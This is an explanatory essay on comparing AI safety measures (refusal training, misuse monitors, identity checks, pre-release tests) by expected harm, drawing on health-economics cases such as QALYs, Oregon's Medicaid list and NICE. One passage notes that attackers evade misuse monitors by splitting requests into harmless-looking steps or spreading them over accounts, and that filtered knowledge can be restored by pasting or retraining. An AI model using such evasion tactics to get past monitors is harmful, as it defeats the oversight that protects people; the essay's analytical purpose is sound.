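# Can one risk metric compare different kinds of AI safety intervention?

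## What a common risk metric has to do

A risk metric is a number that sums up how much harm to expect, such as expected deaths per year or the yearly probability of a defined catastrophe. Engineers in nuclear power and other dangerous industries use such numbers to compare safety measures that have little else in common, such as a spare pump and better operator training. People who build or regulate advanced AI models have a similar choice to make. They can change the model, monitor what people do with it, limit who can use it, or test it before release. They mostly choose among these options without a shared unit for comparing them.

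A developer might have money for one more safety measure this year, and its managers might worry that somebody will use its model to help build a biological weapon. They could pay for more training to make the model refuse dangerous requests, a monitor that catches misuse as it happens, identity checks on customers, or a better pre-release test of what the model can do. The teams responsible could report a refusal rate, the share of attacks caught, the number of accounts rejected, and a test score, but these results measure different things, so the managers can't compare them directly.

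### Four kinds of intervention

Refusal training is a training change, an intervention that alters the model itself. For example, OpenAI trained its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing credentials, according to *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). Developers can also keep hazardous material out of the training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that the developers of Evo 2, a model of genomes, left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) took the same approach with biology text for language models, and the filtered models resisted later attempts to put the knowledge back. Filtering seems to work less well against toxic language or a model's willingness to comply with harmful requests.

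Monitoring means watching inputs, outputs or actions and stopping or reporting the harmful ones. On GPT-5.3-Codex, automated classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) scan for signs of suspicious cyber activity. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, a developer can respond to a detection by blocking the response, ending the session, sending the case to a human reviewer or, if it is severe enough, reporting it to law enforcement.

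Access control limits who can use a model or obtain its weights (the learned numbers that make it up), and on what terms. OpenAI runs a programme for security professionals, now called Daybreak, with two tiers, Blue and Red. According to an OpenAI help page, individual applicants need a paid plan, a physical security key and a completed identity check. In return, the model refuses fewer of their requests. The identity check therefore keeps some people out and also lets the company relax other safeguards for the people it lets in.

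An evaluation is a test of what a model can or will do, or of how well its safeguards work. In April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic decided against a general release of its model Claude Mythos Preview because of a large increase in capabilities, and gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive security work. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a milder response, in which several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

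In both cases the protection came from the decision that followed the test. Much of the literature blurs the distinction between testing a model and acting on the result. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) collected 831 mitigations from 13 documents and defined a mitigation as an action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk. Testing and auditing was the most common of its 23 subcategories, with 127 entries. The Frontier Model Forum keeps its assessments of safeguards in a separate chapter from the safeguards themselves, which is better for counting harm because a test reduces harm only if someone acts on the result. Evaluations help determine whether to use safeguards such as training changes, monitoring and access controls.

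### From risk to expected harm

*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) gives the standard definition of risk in engineering. Kaplan and Garrick say a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it happens? Each scenario *s* forms a triplet with its probability *p* and its damage *x*, and the risk is the whole set of triplets. They distinguish risk from hazard, which is only a source of danger. The ocean is a hazard to anyone who crosses it, but the risk is great in a rowboat and small on an ocean liner. They also add a category for scenarios that nobody has thought of yet, with its own probability.

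A list of triplets is hard to rank, so analysts usually compress it. They multiply the size of each possible harm by its probability and add the results over all the harms they have considered. The sum is the expected harm. For AI misuse, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write it for each route of attack as

expected harm per year = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success.

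*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) splits the first term into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each one makes in a year. The formula is useful here because it is clear which term each safeguard affects.

Now put invented numbers on the developer's problem. Attackers make ten attempts a year with the model's help, each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and a success kills 100,000 people. That gives 10 × 0.01 × 100,000, or 10,000 expected deaths a year. The risk reduction from a measure is the risk without it minus the risk with it, everything else held fixed. Taken one at a time, the four options look like this:

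| Measure | What changes | Expected deaths per year | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Chance of success falls from 1% to 0.5% | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Misuse monitor | Stops 80% of attempts, so two remain | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Identity checks | Attempts fall from ten to five | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Better test | Nothing, until somebody acts on the result | 10,000 | 0 |

On these numbers the developer should buy the monitor, assuming that all four cost the same.

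The test's value depends on the decisions it can change, so its zero is right only if the developer would have released the model whatever the result. If the test led the developer to cancel the release, it could be worth more than the other three measures. Kaplan and Garrick count simple awareness as a safeguard, since a hole in the road around the corner is less of a risk to a driver who knows about it. But the driver is safer because he slows down or steers around the hole.

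"Expected" is also easy to misread. Ten attempts a year, each with a 1% chance of success, means one success per decade on average. Most years would have no deaths, and none would have the expected 10,000.

### What the comparison needs

The table's rows can be compared because they share a unit of harm, a time span and a baseline, and because each relies on an assumed causal path from the measure to the deaths. Real cases rarely have all of these.

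TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* explains that the unit of risk follows from the units of its parts, so damage in euros and probability per year give a risk in euros per year. Anterola and colleagues let each domain have its own harm unit, so their method does not by itself make a cyber figure and a biological figure comparable. Comparing them would still require an exchange rate between money and lives. For automated AI research, where AI systems speed up the development of AI, Anterola and colleagues track the rate of AI progress instead of expected harm, because that risk has no single path to harm. This leaves one of their three risk areas without an expected-harm figure to compare.

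Differing time spans are a less obvious problem. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage. Anterola and colleagues start their cyber model from an estimate of global cybercrime damage, about $500 billion a year, and warn that it is not directly comparable to the billion-dollar threshold. The threshold in SB 53 covers property damage from a single incident, while the global estimate is a yearly total that includes spending on defence.

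The baseline is the level of risk from which a change is measured, and analysts have more than one to choose from. Victims reported $16.6 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2024, roughly a thirtieth of the global estimate. A safeguard that cuts cybercrime losses by 1% is worth $166 million a year if the baseline is the FBI figure, but about $5 billion if it is the global estimate.

A baseline can also mean the world without the AI system, and the risk the system adds to that world is its uplift. The invented example rested on the unstated assumption that attackers who lose the model give up. Suppose instead that they carry on without it, with a 0.2% chance of success. All ten attempts would then produce 2,000 expected deaths a year with no AI involved, so the model's uplift is 8,000. The monitor now leaves 3,600 expected deaths, because the eight attackers it stops still have their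 0.2% chance. Identity checks leave 6,000. Refusal training still leaves 5,000, provided the attackers stay with the weakened model. The monitor still leaves the fewest expected deaths, but changing the assumption about what attackers do when they lose access has broken the tie between refusal training and identity checks.

A common metric also has to trace the causal path from an intervention to the harm it prevents. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, argue that a model's capabilities are a source of risk and only an input to a risk estimate. A data filter might lower a model's score on a biology test by 20 points. To convert that drop into deaths prevented, an analyst has to argue that the lost knowledge mattered for some step in making a weapon, that attackers could not get it elsewhere, and that failing at the step would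 have stopped them. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a user can restore the missing knowledge by pasting it into the conversation or training the model further, which weakens the argument. Many entries in the MIT collection do not specify which risk they address, so an analyst cannot begin to trace a causal path for them.

AI companies usually test a model for a dangerous capability and apply a set of mitigations if it passes some threshold. Murray and colleagues argue that measuring the risk itself is worth the effort, because otherwise nobody can know how much the mitigations reduce it or whether they are sufficient. That seems right, though it doesn't show that anyone can measure the risk.

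### Ranking, sufficiency and credit

How accurate the number must be depends on how the developer will use it. Ranking needs the least accuracy, because an error that multiplies every option's figure by the same amount doesn't change the order. For example, if attackers make 100 attempts a year instead of ten, every figure in the table rises tenfold. An error about a single measure can change the order. The Forum warns that attackers can get around some monitors by splitting a malicious request into harmless-looking steps or spreading it over several accounts. If these tactics cut the monitor's catch rate from 80% to 40%, it leaves 6,000 expected deaths and ranks below both training and identity checks.

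Deciding whether enough has been done also requires knowing the absolute level of risk. Suppose a regulator tolerates 3,000 expected deaths a year, an unacceptably high limit used only for illustration. The monitor passes with 2,000. With 20 attempts a year, it leaves 4,000 and fails, although it is still the best of the four. AI companies have mostly avoided this question. Bengio and colleagues note that the companies' safety frameworks typically set no explicit quantitative limit on risk, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power. Kaplan and Garrick would object to a limit on risk alone. In their view, a risk can be judged acceptable only together with the costs and benefits of the option it belongs to, and even a small risk is unacceptable if a cheap measure would remove it.

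The most demanding use of a common risk metric is working out how much each safeguard contributes when several run together. This also requires knowing how the safeguards overlap and whether they fail at the same time.

### Equal expected deaths, different worst cases

Even an accurate expected value can leave out something a decision maker cares about. The 10,000 expected deaths in the invented example could instead come from two sources. Smaller attacks happen once a year on average and kill 5,000 people each. A pandemic that would kill a million people has a 1 in 200 chance of happening each year, which also comes to 5,000 expected deaths a year. One measure would end the smaller attacks and another would remove the chance of the pandemic. Each would prevent 5,000 expected deaths a year, so they score the same on the metric.

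Haimes makes the same criticism in *Water System Complexity and the Misuse of Modeling and Optimization*, using polluted groundwater as an example. A 10% chance of 2 parts per billion of a solvent and a 1 in 100,000 chance of 20,000 parts per billion each add 0.2 parts per billion to the expected contamination, but no water manager would treat them as the same problem. Haimes would keep the expected value and add a second number, the expected damage given that an extreme event occurs.

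There is a case for accepting that the two measures tie. Expected value is easy to understand and summarises an option in one figure, as *Improbable Is Not Impossible* acknowledges, although it makes the same objection as Haimes. Somebody who counts every death equally, whether one person dies or a million others die too, has no reason to prefer either measure. Rockafellar and Royset, in *Engineering Decisions under Risk-Averseness*, call a decision maker who relies on expected values risk-neutral; a risk-averse one may give extra weight to the worst outcomes. A developer or a government cannot use the arithmetic to decide which attitude it should take towards a pandemic.

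Kaplan and Garrick reject reducing risk to a single number, which they call "not a big enough concept". They write that risk is probability *and* consequence, and that the common phrase "probability times consequence" is misleading. They would draw a curve showing, for each level of damage, the probability of at least that much. If the curves of two designs cross, neither design is simply safer. An analyst can still rank them by choosing a weight for each level of damage, but this loses a lot of information. Kaplan and Garrick would rather show the decision maker both curves and ask whether the better one is worth the extra money.

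Switching to the other common metric, the yearly probability of a catastrophe, moves the choice of weights into the definition of a catastrophe. With a threshold of 50 deaths, close to the one in the two state laws, the invented world has about 201 catastrophes in 200 years. Ending the smaller attacks would leave one of them, while preventing the pandemic would leave 200. With a threshold of 100,000 deaths, the ranking reverses because only the pandemic counts as a catastrophe, so ending the smaller attacks would prevent none.

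## Health spending: a common unit for vaccines, surgery and seat belts

A health service with a fixed budget has to choose between measures that do different kinds of good. A vaccine prevents deaths among people who might never have fallen ill. A hip replacement lets somebody walk without pain but saves no lives. If the health service counted only deaths prevented, as the AI developer in the invented example did, the hip replacement would score zero. Health economists therefore count years of life and adjust each year for the person's health.

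### Building a year of healthy life

One quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, is a year in full health. To calculate QALYs, an analyst multiplies the years a patient can expect to live by a coefficient between 0 and 1 for the quality of those years (Allhoff, 2005, *The Oregon Plan and QALYs*). Ten years at a quality of 0.7 equal seven QALYs.

The coefficients come from surveys. *Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences* (US Office of Technology Assessment, 1992) describes several ways of asking. With a rating scale, people place a condition between death at 0 and perfect health at 100. With a time trade-off, they say how many years of life they would give up to be healthier, so someone who would accept seven healthy years in place of ten years with the condition gives it a weight of 0.7. In a standard gamble, they choose between living with the condition for certain and taking a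 treatment that might cure or kill them. Researchers used the rating scale most often because it is the easiest to run, but respondents don't have to give anything up.

Researchers can't survey people about every possible condition, so they build the weights from parts. The Quality of Well-Being scale, for example, starts at 1 and subtracts a penalty for a symptom and for each limit on daily life. Someone who has a bad cough (0.257), spends the day in bed (0.077) and can't work but can still wash and dress (0.061) scores 0.605 for that day.

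The disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, which is common in global health, measures health lost rather than health gained. Its weights run from 0 for full health to 1 for death. A person who lives ten years with a condition weighted 0.3 and then dies 20 years early accounts for (10 × 0.3) + 20 = 23 DALYs. The benefit of a health programme is the number of DALYs it averts.

Analysts compare treatments by dividing each one's extra cost by the extra QALYs it provides, both relative to current treatment. Suppose a health service vaccinates 10,000 people at $50 each. The vaccine prevents 100 illnesses, which saves $100,000 in treatment and leaves a net cost of $400,000. Each patient would have lost 0.1 QALYs to the illness, and one would also have died, losing 40 healthy years. The vaccine therefore gains 50 QALYs at $8,000 each. A hip replacement costs $15,000 and raises a patient's quality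 of life from 0.6 to 0.8 for 15 years, which gains three QALYs at $5,000 each.

On these invented numbers, the operation is the better buy. If the operation raised quality of life only to 0.7, each QALY would cost $10,000 and the vaccine would be the better buy, so a difference of 0.1 in a survey answer can change the ranking.

The ratio also depends on what is already in place. Baker (1999), in lecture notes on health economics, illustrates this with the physician David Eddy's figures for cervical cancer screening. A yearly test costs about $40,000 per year of life gained compared with no screening, but about $1.2 million compared with a test every two years, because most of these cancers grow slowly and the less frequent test already catches them. (Both figures discount future years by 5% a year.) Similarly, an AI developer adding a fourth safeguard to three existing ones could overstate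 the new safeguard's benefit by comparing it with no safeguards at all.

### Five hundred ways to save a life

*Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) used this kind of ratio to compare 587 measures from medicine, injury prevention and toxin control. It is the closest precedent for ranking different kinds of AI safeguards.

Tengs and colleagues collected published economic analyses from the United States, keeping 229 of about 1,200 documents. They defined an intervention as any behaviour or technology that makes premature death less likely in a given group of people, and measured each one by its net cost per year of life saved. The original analysts had used different methods, so the team set common definitions and revised the published estimates to fit them where it could.

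| Type of measure | Median cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|
| Medicine | $19,000 |
| Injury reduction | $48,000 |
| Toxin control | $2,800,000 |
| All measures | $42,000 |

The median toxin control cost almost 150 times as much per year of life saved as the median medical measure. Individual measures varied far more, from some that saved more money than they cost to others that cost over $10 billion per year of life saved. If these figures are even roughly right, a country could save many more lives on the same budget by moving money from the expensive measures to the cheap ones.

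The team used plain years of life, not QALYs. That makes the comparison simpler, but it doesn't count the nonfatal spinal injuries that seat belts prevent or the cleaner rivers that result from a rule against a toxic chemical. The evidence behind the ratios is also uneven. Vaccines have usually been through trials, while estimates for toxins are often extrapolated from high doses to the low ones people encounter in daily life.

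Individual figures can also be badly wrong. The National Center for Policy Analysis, a US think tank, summarised follow-up work on 185 of these measures and put seat belts on school buses at about $2.8 million per year of life saved. It also said the belts would cost $1.6 million a year and save one child's life a year. A child has decades left to live, so those figures imply a cost of well under $100,000 per year of life saved. At least one of the numbers must be wrong, and the error is large enough to move seat belts from among the least cost-effective measures to near the middle.

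### Oregon's list

Tengs and colleagues only had to publish their ratios. Oregon tried to run a health budget with them.

In 1987 Oregon's legislature stopped paying for most organ transplants under Medicaid, the public insurance programme for Americans on low incomes. Medicaid then refused a bone-marrow transplant to Coby Howard, a boy with leukaemia, and the refusal caused a public outcry. According to Baker, legislators wanted a more defensible way to make such decisions. They planned to cover everyone below the federal poverty line, about 210,000 people instead of 130,000, and to pay for this by covering fewer treatments.

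The job of ranking the treatments went to a new Health Services Commission. DiPrete and Coffman, in *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon*, tell the story from the inside, since both worked on the plan. The commission broke medicine down into pairs of a condition and a treatment, such as appendicitis and removal of the appendix. Outcome studies didn't exist for most of them, so it asked hundreds of specialists what would happen to patients with and without the treatment. A telephone survey of 1,001 residents supplied the quality weights. The commission then calculated, for each pair,

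cost per QALY = cost of treatment ÷ [(quality of life with treatment − quality of life without it) × years the effect lasts].

Removing an appendix came out at $122 per QALY. The commission ranked about 1,600 pairs this way, with the cheapest QALYs at the top. The state would then work down the list, adding up the expected spending, and draw a line where the money ran out.

The first list, in 1990, was very unpopular. The American Prospect's *Unhealthy Rations* (1991) criticized it for ranking treatment for thumb-sucking far above treatment for cystic fibrosis, and for putting care for AIDS patients at the very bottom. Capping a tooth ranked about level with surgery for an ectopic pregnancy, which can be fatal if untreated.

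The tooth caps ranked so high because the formula divides by cost. One operation does far more good than one cap, but the money for it would cap 105 teeth, and by the formula the combined benefit of those caps roughly equalled saving one life. Eddy defended this part of the exercise, arguing that a surprising result isn't necessarily a mistake, since people who already know what is important don't need a cost-effectiveness analysis. He also said some critics had ignored costs.

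In a 1991 paper, the physician David Hadorn concluded that the outrage arose because the formula conflicted with the "rule of rescue", people's sense that they have a duty to save an endangered life whenever they can. He argued that no public health plan could survive if it ignored this rule. *Resource allocation in the Covid-19 health crisis* traces the idea to the ethicist Albert Jonsen, who had worked on assessments of medical technology. Jonsen noticed in 1986 that officials would accept efficiency as a reason to refuse treatments that improve life, but not treatments that save it.

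The commission gave up the formula and sorted treatments into 17 categories, which it ranked mainly by what the public said it valued. Treatments that prevent death and lead to full recovery came first, and maternity care came second. Effectiveness and cost affected the order only within a category. Commissioners then moved items "by hand" where the result looked wrong. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that the new list had 709 items and that legislators funded the first 587. Surgery for a slipped disc, at 588, was the first treatment not covered.

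Federal officials rejected the plan in 1992. They said the quality-of-life survey might reflect prejudice against disabled people, which would conflict with the Americans with Disabilities Act. Oregon removed the survey results, relied more on the commissioners' judgement and got approval in 1993.

Oregon began using a formula again in 2006. It multiplies a weight for the type of care, from 100 for maternity care down to 1 for inconsequential care, by scores for the harm the condition does, how well treatment works and how often patients need it, and uses cost only to break ties. According to the Oregon Health Authority's *Prioritization Methodology*, commissioners adjusted fewer than 5% of the items by hand, compared with over 70% under the previous method. The new formula probably fits their judgement better because the category weights already reflect much of that judgement.

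The list saved little money. The Incidental Economist's *Blindly applying cost effectiveness to coverage decisions is dumb* cites research by Oberlander and colleagues that put the saving at about 2%. One reason, according to DiPrete and Coffman, is that much of the most expensive care ranks high. They still call the list a success at guiding spending decisions and making them more explicit and accountable, and they report that it had covered over 1.5 million people by 2007.

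Oregon is ending its use of the ranked list to decide coverage. Oregon Health Authority's *Oregon Health Plan (OHP) Benefit Update Project* explains that the federal government told the state to phase out the waiver that allows this by January 1, 2027. From then on, the state cannot refuse a treatment because of its position on the list.

### Bad data or a bad method?

Oregon's first list was based on poor numbers, so it doesn't prove that a single metric can't rank medical care, though people often cite it as proof.

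Tengs, Meyer and colleagues (1996), in *Oregon's medicaid ranking and cost-effectiveness*, compared the state's lists with Oregon's own cost-effectiveness data and with estimates from the economic literature. They used rank correlation, which is +1 if two lists have the same order and close to 0 if the orders are unrelated. The 1990 list had a correlation of +0.99 with Oregon's data, so the commission had applied its formula faithfully. Its correlation with the published estimates was −0.08, which means the list was almost unrelated to the ranking those estimates would have produced. The 1991 list, which the commissioners had adjusted by hand, had a correlation of +0.39 with the published estimates.

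Eddy also blamed the data in part. *Cost Containment in Oregon*, a letter replying to his review, summarises his view that the cost figures contained errors and the descriptions of health states were imprecise. According to Baker's notes, the categories were also too broad, and the commission had misjudged how long some benefits last. Such mistakes could easily rank treatment for thumb-sucking above treatment for cystic fibrosis.

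DiPrete and Coffman blame the method, writing that a cost-utility formula can measure the cost of fixing a condition but not the importance of treating it. This isn't quite right, since the quality weights are supposed to measure importance. If crooked teeth barely affect someone's life, treating them should gain very few QALYs. But a treatment with a tiny gain will still rank high if it is cheap enough, and more accurate data wouldn't change that.

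There is also evidence that the weights measure the wrong thing for rationing decisions. *Individual utilities are inconsistent with rationing choices*, a 1996 study, found that the values people place on health states don't match the choices they make when rationing care between patients. The study presents this mismatch as a partial explanation of Oregon's failure. When people were asked directly how they would trade some patients off against others, their answers were too inconsistent to replace the standard methods.

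The American Prospect went further and called the project logically impossible, because nobody can measure relief from suffering against the partial recovery of a lost ability. But a health service that pays for one and not the other has still compared them. The formula at least lets people see the exchange rate and object to it, as they did with the 105 teeth.

### A price range with exceptions

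England has kept a common unit for longer by allowing exceptions to it. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) recommends which treatments the National Health Service should fund. It usually compares a new treatment's cost per QALY with a range of acceptable prices. The range was £20,000 to £30,000 when Charlton (2021) described the system in *Does NICE apply the rule of rescue*. In December 2025 the British government announced that the range would rise to £25,000 to £35,000 from April 2026, as part of a medicines deal with the United States.

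NICE also considers other factors, some of which have become official exceptions. In 2005 health managers in Stoke refused to fund the breast cancer drug Herceptin for a patient, then gave way after pressure from the health secretary. *Explaining rule of rescue obligations in healthcare allocation* argues that cases like this led NICE to relax its limit for life-extending treatments in 2009. In 2022 NICE replaced the higher limit, £50,000 per QALY, with extra weight for QALYs gained by people with severe conditions.

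The exception for very rare diseases is larger. NICE would generally accept up to £100,000 per QALY for these drugs, and up to £300,000 if the health gain was big enough. By 2021 it had assessed 13 drugs under these rules and recommended all of them. Charlton cites evidence that the health service can produce a QALY elsewhere for £5,000 to £15,000. Other patients could therefore lose 6 to 60 QALYs for each QALY gained from such a drug.

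NICE says that it cannot apply the rule of rescue, but Charlton finds that its approach to rare diseases is consistent with the rule, because the patients are seriously ill, easy to identify and expensive to help. She objects that NICE has never fully explained what else justifies the higher limits, though she doesn't claim that the rule is its actual motive. The common unit makes this criticism possible because it shows how much other patients might be giving up.

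### Disability, age and fairness

Adding up QALYs treats a year with a quality weight of 0.5 as half as good as a year in full health. Critics object that this makes disabled people's lives count for less, especially if healthy people supply the weights. Healthy people may rate a condition as worse than the patients who live with it do.

Allhoff replies that such a bias would cancel out, because every score would be too low and the order of treatments would stay the same. This would be true if the bias shrank every benefit by the same proportion, but it makes life-saving treatment look worse and cures look better. Suppose healthy raters give a condition 0.6 and patients give it 0.8. A treatment that gives somebody ten more years of life with the condition is worth six QALYs on the healthy raters' weight and eight on the patients', so it could rank either below or above a treatment worth seven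 QALYs to somebody else. A cure for the condition that lasts ten years is worth four QALYs on the healthy raters' weight but only two on the patients'.

More accurate surveys would solve only part of the problem, because saving a disabled person's life would still gain fewer QALYs. Dropping quality weights altogether would also disadvantage disabled people, because a treatment that eases a disability but doesn't cure it or prolong life would count as having no benefit. Robert Kaplan, who developed the index that Oregon adapted, was angry when the federal government made the state remove the weights. One compromise is to count every extra year of life at full value and use the weights only for improvements in quality.

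To illustrate the argument about age, Baker compares a woman who would gain 59 years from treatment at 21 with one who would gain five years at 75. If we count years, the younger woman's treatment is worth 12 times as much as the older woman's. A 5% discount rate raises the ratio to 61, mostly because the older woman's treatment is more than 50 years in the future. If both women needed treatment today, discounting would lower the ratio to about four.

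A defender of the QALY can say it treats everyone equally, because a year counts the same whoever lives it. Some would add that a 75-year-old has already had most of a normal life. Others believe both women have an equal claim to rescue, however long they would live afterwards. More data on survival can't settle this disagreement.

Fairness between people with different needs raises the same problem as the 105 teeth. In a sum of QALYs, one large benefit to a dying patient counts the same as many tiny benefits to people who are almost well, if the totals are equal. Charlton sees strong moral arguments for giving priority to the people in greatest need, but finds much less support for favouring a victim just because we can identify them. An analyst can give severe conditions extra weight and keep a single scale, but somebody has to choose the weight.

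### Putting a price on AI safety work

Writers on the online forums LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum have tried to value AI safety work with a similar ratio. They replace QALYs with the probability of an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. A "microdoom" is a one-in-a-million chance of such a catastrophe. They might estimate how many microdooms an average career in AI safety prevents, or how much money is worth spending to remove 0.01% of existential risk.

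Even the unit can be unclear. A figure of 0.01% equals 100 microdooms if it means a hundredth of a percentage point, but only 10 if it means 0.01% of an existing 10% risk.

A simple version of the career estimate divides the whole field's effect by the number of people in it. Suppose that 5,000 people work on AI safety and that together they lower the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. That is 10,000 microdooms, or two per career. With about eight billion people alive, two microdooms are worth 16,000 expected lives. If the field lowers the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point, each career is worth a tenth as much. The answer depends almost entirely on the assumed total reduction in risk, which comes from the writer's judgement or expert forecasts rather than a trial. An average per career also doesn't help a developer decide whether to spend its next million dollars on monitoring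 or on refusal training.

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, did compare specific projects. They asked 14 experts from industry, government and civil society to rate the importance of a range of AI security projects from 1 to 5. Seven other experts rated the effort each project would take, and researchers counted the serious efforts already under way. The team then calculated

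cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ [average effort × (existing efforts + 1)].

The last term assumes that a new project shares the credit equally with existing ones. The scores below cover several kinds of intervention, including protecting model weights and evaluating systems by auditing them or by attacking them (red-teaming).

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Hub of AI security resources | 8.75 | 2.29 |
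| Auditing protocols for AI companies and systems | 36.83 | 1.74 |
| Specifications for top-tier red-teaming | 18.00 | 1.27 |
| National strategy to deter theft and sabotage | 46.89 | 0.18 |
| Tamper-proof hardware for model weights | 35.54 | 0.03 |
| Confidential computing for AI systems | 42.73 | 0.02 |

The hub, a public collection of guidance and tools, ranked first on cost-effectiveness, while the deterrence strategy ranked first on importance. Importance varies about fivefold in this table, but the number it is divided by to get cost-effectiveness varies several hundredfold, from about 4 for the hub to roughly 2,000 for confidential computing. Cheap projects that nobody else is doing therefore rank highest, much as cheap treatments did in Oregon.

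The importance scores are less precise than their decimals suggest, because one expert's rating can change them a lot. Before averaging, the team converted the ratings of 1 to 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the descriptions it had given the experts. Changing one rating from 4 to 5 therefore adds 90 points to the total. The published mean and standard deviation for the hub are possible only if 12 experts rated it and exactly one gave it a 5. If that expert had given it a 4, its importance would have been 1.25 and its cost-effectiveness about 0.33, and it would have fallen from first place to outside the top ten.

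Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that the panels were small and that the conversion may amplify extreme ratings. They also disclose that Irregular, where Gekker and two co-authors work, sells red-teaming and auditing services, although outside experts supplied the ratings. The scores have no unit of harm, so a score of 2.29 can't be converted into deaths or catastrophes prevented. Readers can use the scores to rank projects, but not to judge whether any project is worth doing.

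Oregon's commission also relied on expert judgement for most of its outcome estimates. Researchers could later check its ranking because health economists had already published estimates, often based on trials, for many of the same treatments. AI security has no comparable body of measured results, so nobody can run the same check on these scores.

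## Medical tests and the value of an AI evaluation

Health services must decide whether to pay for brain scans out of the same budget that buys vaccines and hip replacements, so health economists needed to measure the benefits of all three in the same unit. A scan does not cure patients itself, so they value it by the improvement in health that comes from the changes in treatment it leads to. The same method works for an AI evaluation, but the result depends heavily on what the developer believed before the evaluation and what it is prepared to do afterwards.

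### From accuracy to health

Two numbers describe the accuracy of a yes-or-no test. Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom the test correctly flags. Specificity is the share of people without it whom the test correctly clears. A test with 80% sensitivity misses one ill patient in five, and a test with 90% specificity gives a false alarm for one healthy person in ten.

Neither number measures health. Ferrante di Ruffano, Harris and colleagues (2023), in *Health technology assessment of diagnostic tests*, compared the methods of seven health agencies and found that all of them consider accuracy insufficient. The result also has to change what doctors do, and that change has to make patients healthier. A test can be accurate and change treatment without improving health. *Using patient management as a surrogate for patient health outcomes* cites a 1977 study of head CT scans,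 in which Fineberg and colleagues called the effect on treatment plans only a "way-station" on the path to the patient's outcome.

Ideally, researchers would randomly give some patients the test and others usual care, then see which group ends up healthier. Such trials are rare, so several agencies, including NICE, use a linked-evidence approach, which combines separate studies of how accurate the test is, how doctors respond to the results and how well the treatments work. Analysts often put these together in a decision tree, a diagram that branches at each test result and treatment. They multiply the probabilities along each path by the outcome at its end, then add up the products.

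### A gene test after a stroke

Doctors in the UK often prescribe clopidogrel after a stroke to prevent another one. About a third of people in the UK carry variants of a gene that make the drug work less well. A cheek swab can identify the carriers, so that doctors can give them another treatment. *Clinical and cost-effectiveness of clopidogrel resistance genotype testing after ischaemic stroke* (Carroll, Lopez Manzano and colleagues, 2024) estimates what the test is worth.

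Only two studies had followed patients from test to outcome. Both suggested that testing roughly halved the risk of strokes and similar events, but the estimates were so uncertain that testing might have had no effect. Carroll and colleagues therefore linked other evidence. They assumed that a bedside test finds 99% of carriers and gives no false alarms, though 8% of tests fail to produce a result. Carriers on clopidogrel have strokes at 1.46 times the rate of non-carriers. For carriers on the alternative, dipyridamole with aspirin, the team assumed a ratio of 1.01. This was the weakest assumption, because they found no trial of that combination in carriers.

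A decision tree covered the first 90 days, and a second model followed patients year by year for the rest of their lives. Among patients whose first stroke was not minor, the bedside test gained 0.21 QALYs each and saved £1,823. Counting a QALY as worth £20,000, the net benefit was £6,066 per patient. The team then varied its assumptions:

| Scenario | Net benefit per patient |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | £6,066 |
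| 56.8% of patients are carriers, up from 32.1% | £10,111 |
| Patients are 40 years old on average | £9,318 |
| Carriers get aspirin alone as the alternative | £4,322 |
| Only 69.9% of carriers get the alternative | £3,162 |
| Patients had a minor stroke or "mini-stroke" | £2,644 |

The test is equally accurate in every row, but its value varies almost fourfold depending on who takes it, which drug they can have instead and whether their doctors act on the result. The 69.9% comes from a study of how often doctors follow genetic recommendations, so it is realistic.

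NICE's *CYP2C19 genotype testing to guide clopidogrel use after ischaemic stroke* (2024) recommended the test, but according to a NICE notice, NHS England has not been able to fund routine testing from its recurring budgets. Patients who never get the test don't benefit from it, even if its estimated benefit is large.

### What a release test is worth

Economists call the benefit of a test its value of information, meaning the expected improvement in a decision that comes from learning a result before deciding:

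value of information = expected loss under the best decision without the test − expected loss under the best decision with it.

*Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (Böttcher and Felder, 2025) reports that Peirce used a version of this idea for tornado forecasts in 1884.

To apply it to AI, suppose a developer thinks, before any test, that there is a 10% chance its new model is dangerous. This probability is called the prior. Releasing a dangerous model does 100 units of harm, in whatever unit the developer chooses. Withholding any model does 20 units of harm, because people lose the use of it. Releasing a safe model does no harm.

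Without a test, releasing the model has an expected loss of 10 and withholding it has a loss of 20, so the developer should release it. With a test that has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the developer withholds the model if the test flags it and releases it otherwise.

| Model and result | Probability | Loss | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous and flagged | 8% | 20 | 1.6 |
| Dangerous but missed | 2% | 100 | 2.0 |
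| Safe but flagged | 9% | 20 | 1.8 |
| Safe and cleared | 81% | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | | 5.4 |

The test lowers the expected loss from 10 to 5.4, so it is worth 4.6 before the cost of running it. If its sensitivity were only 40%, the expected loss would be 8.6 and the test would be worth 1.4. Halving the sensitivity removes about 70% of the value because the test catches half as many dangerous models but causes as many false alarms.

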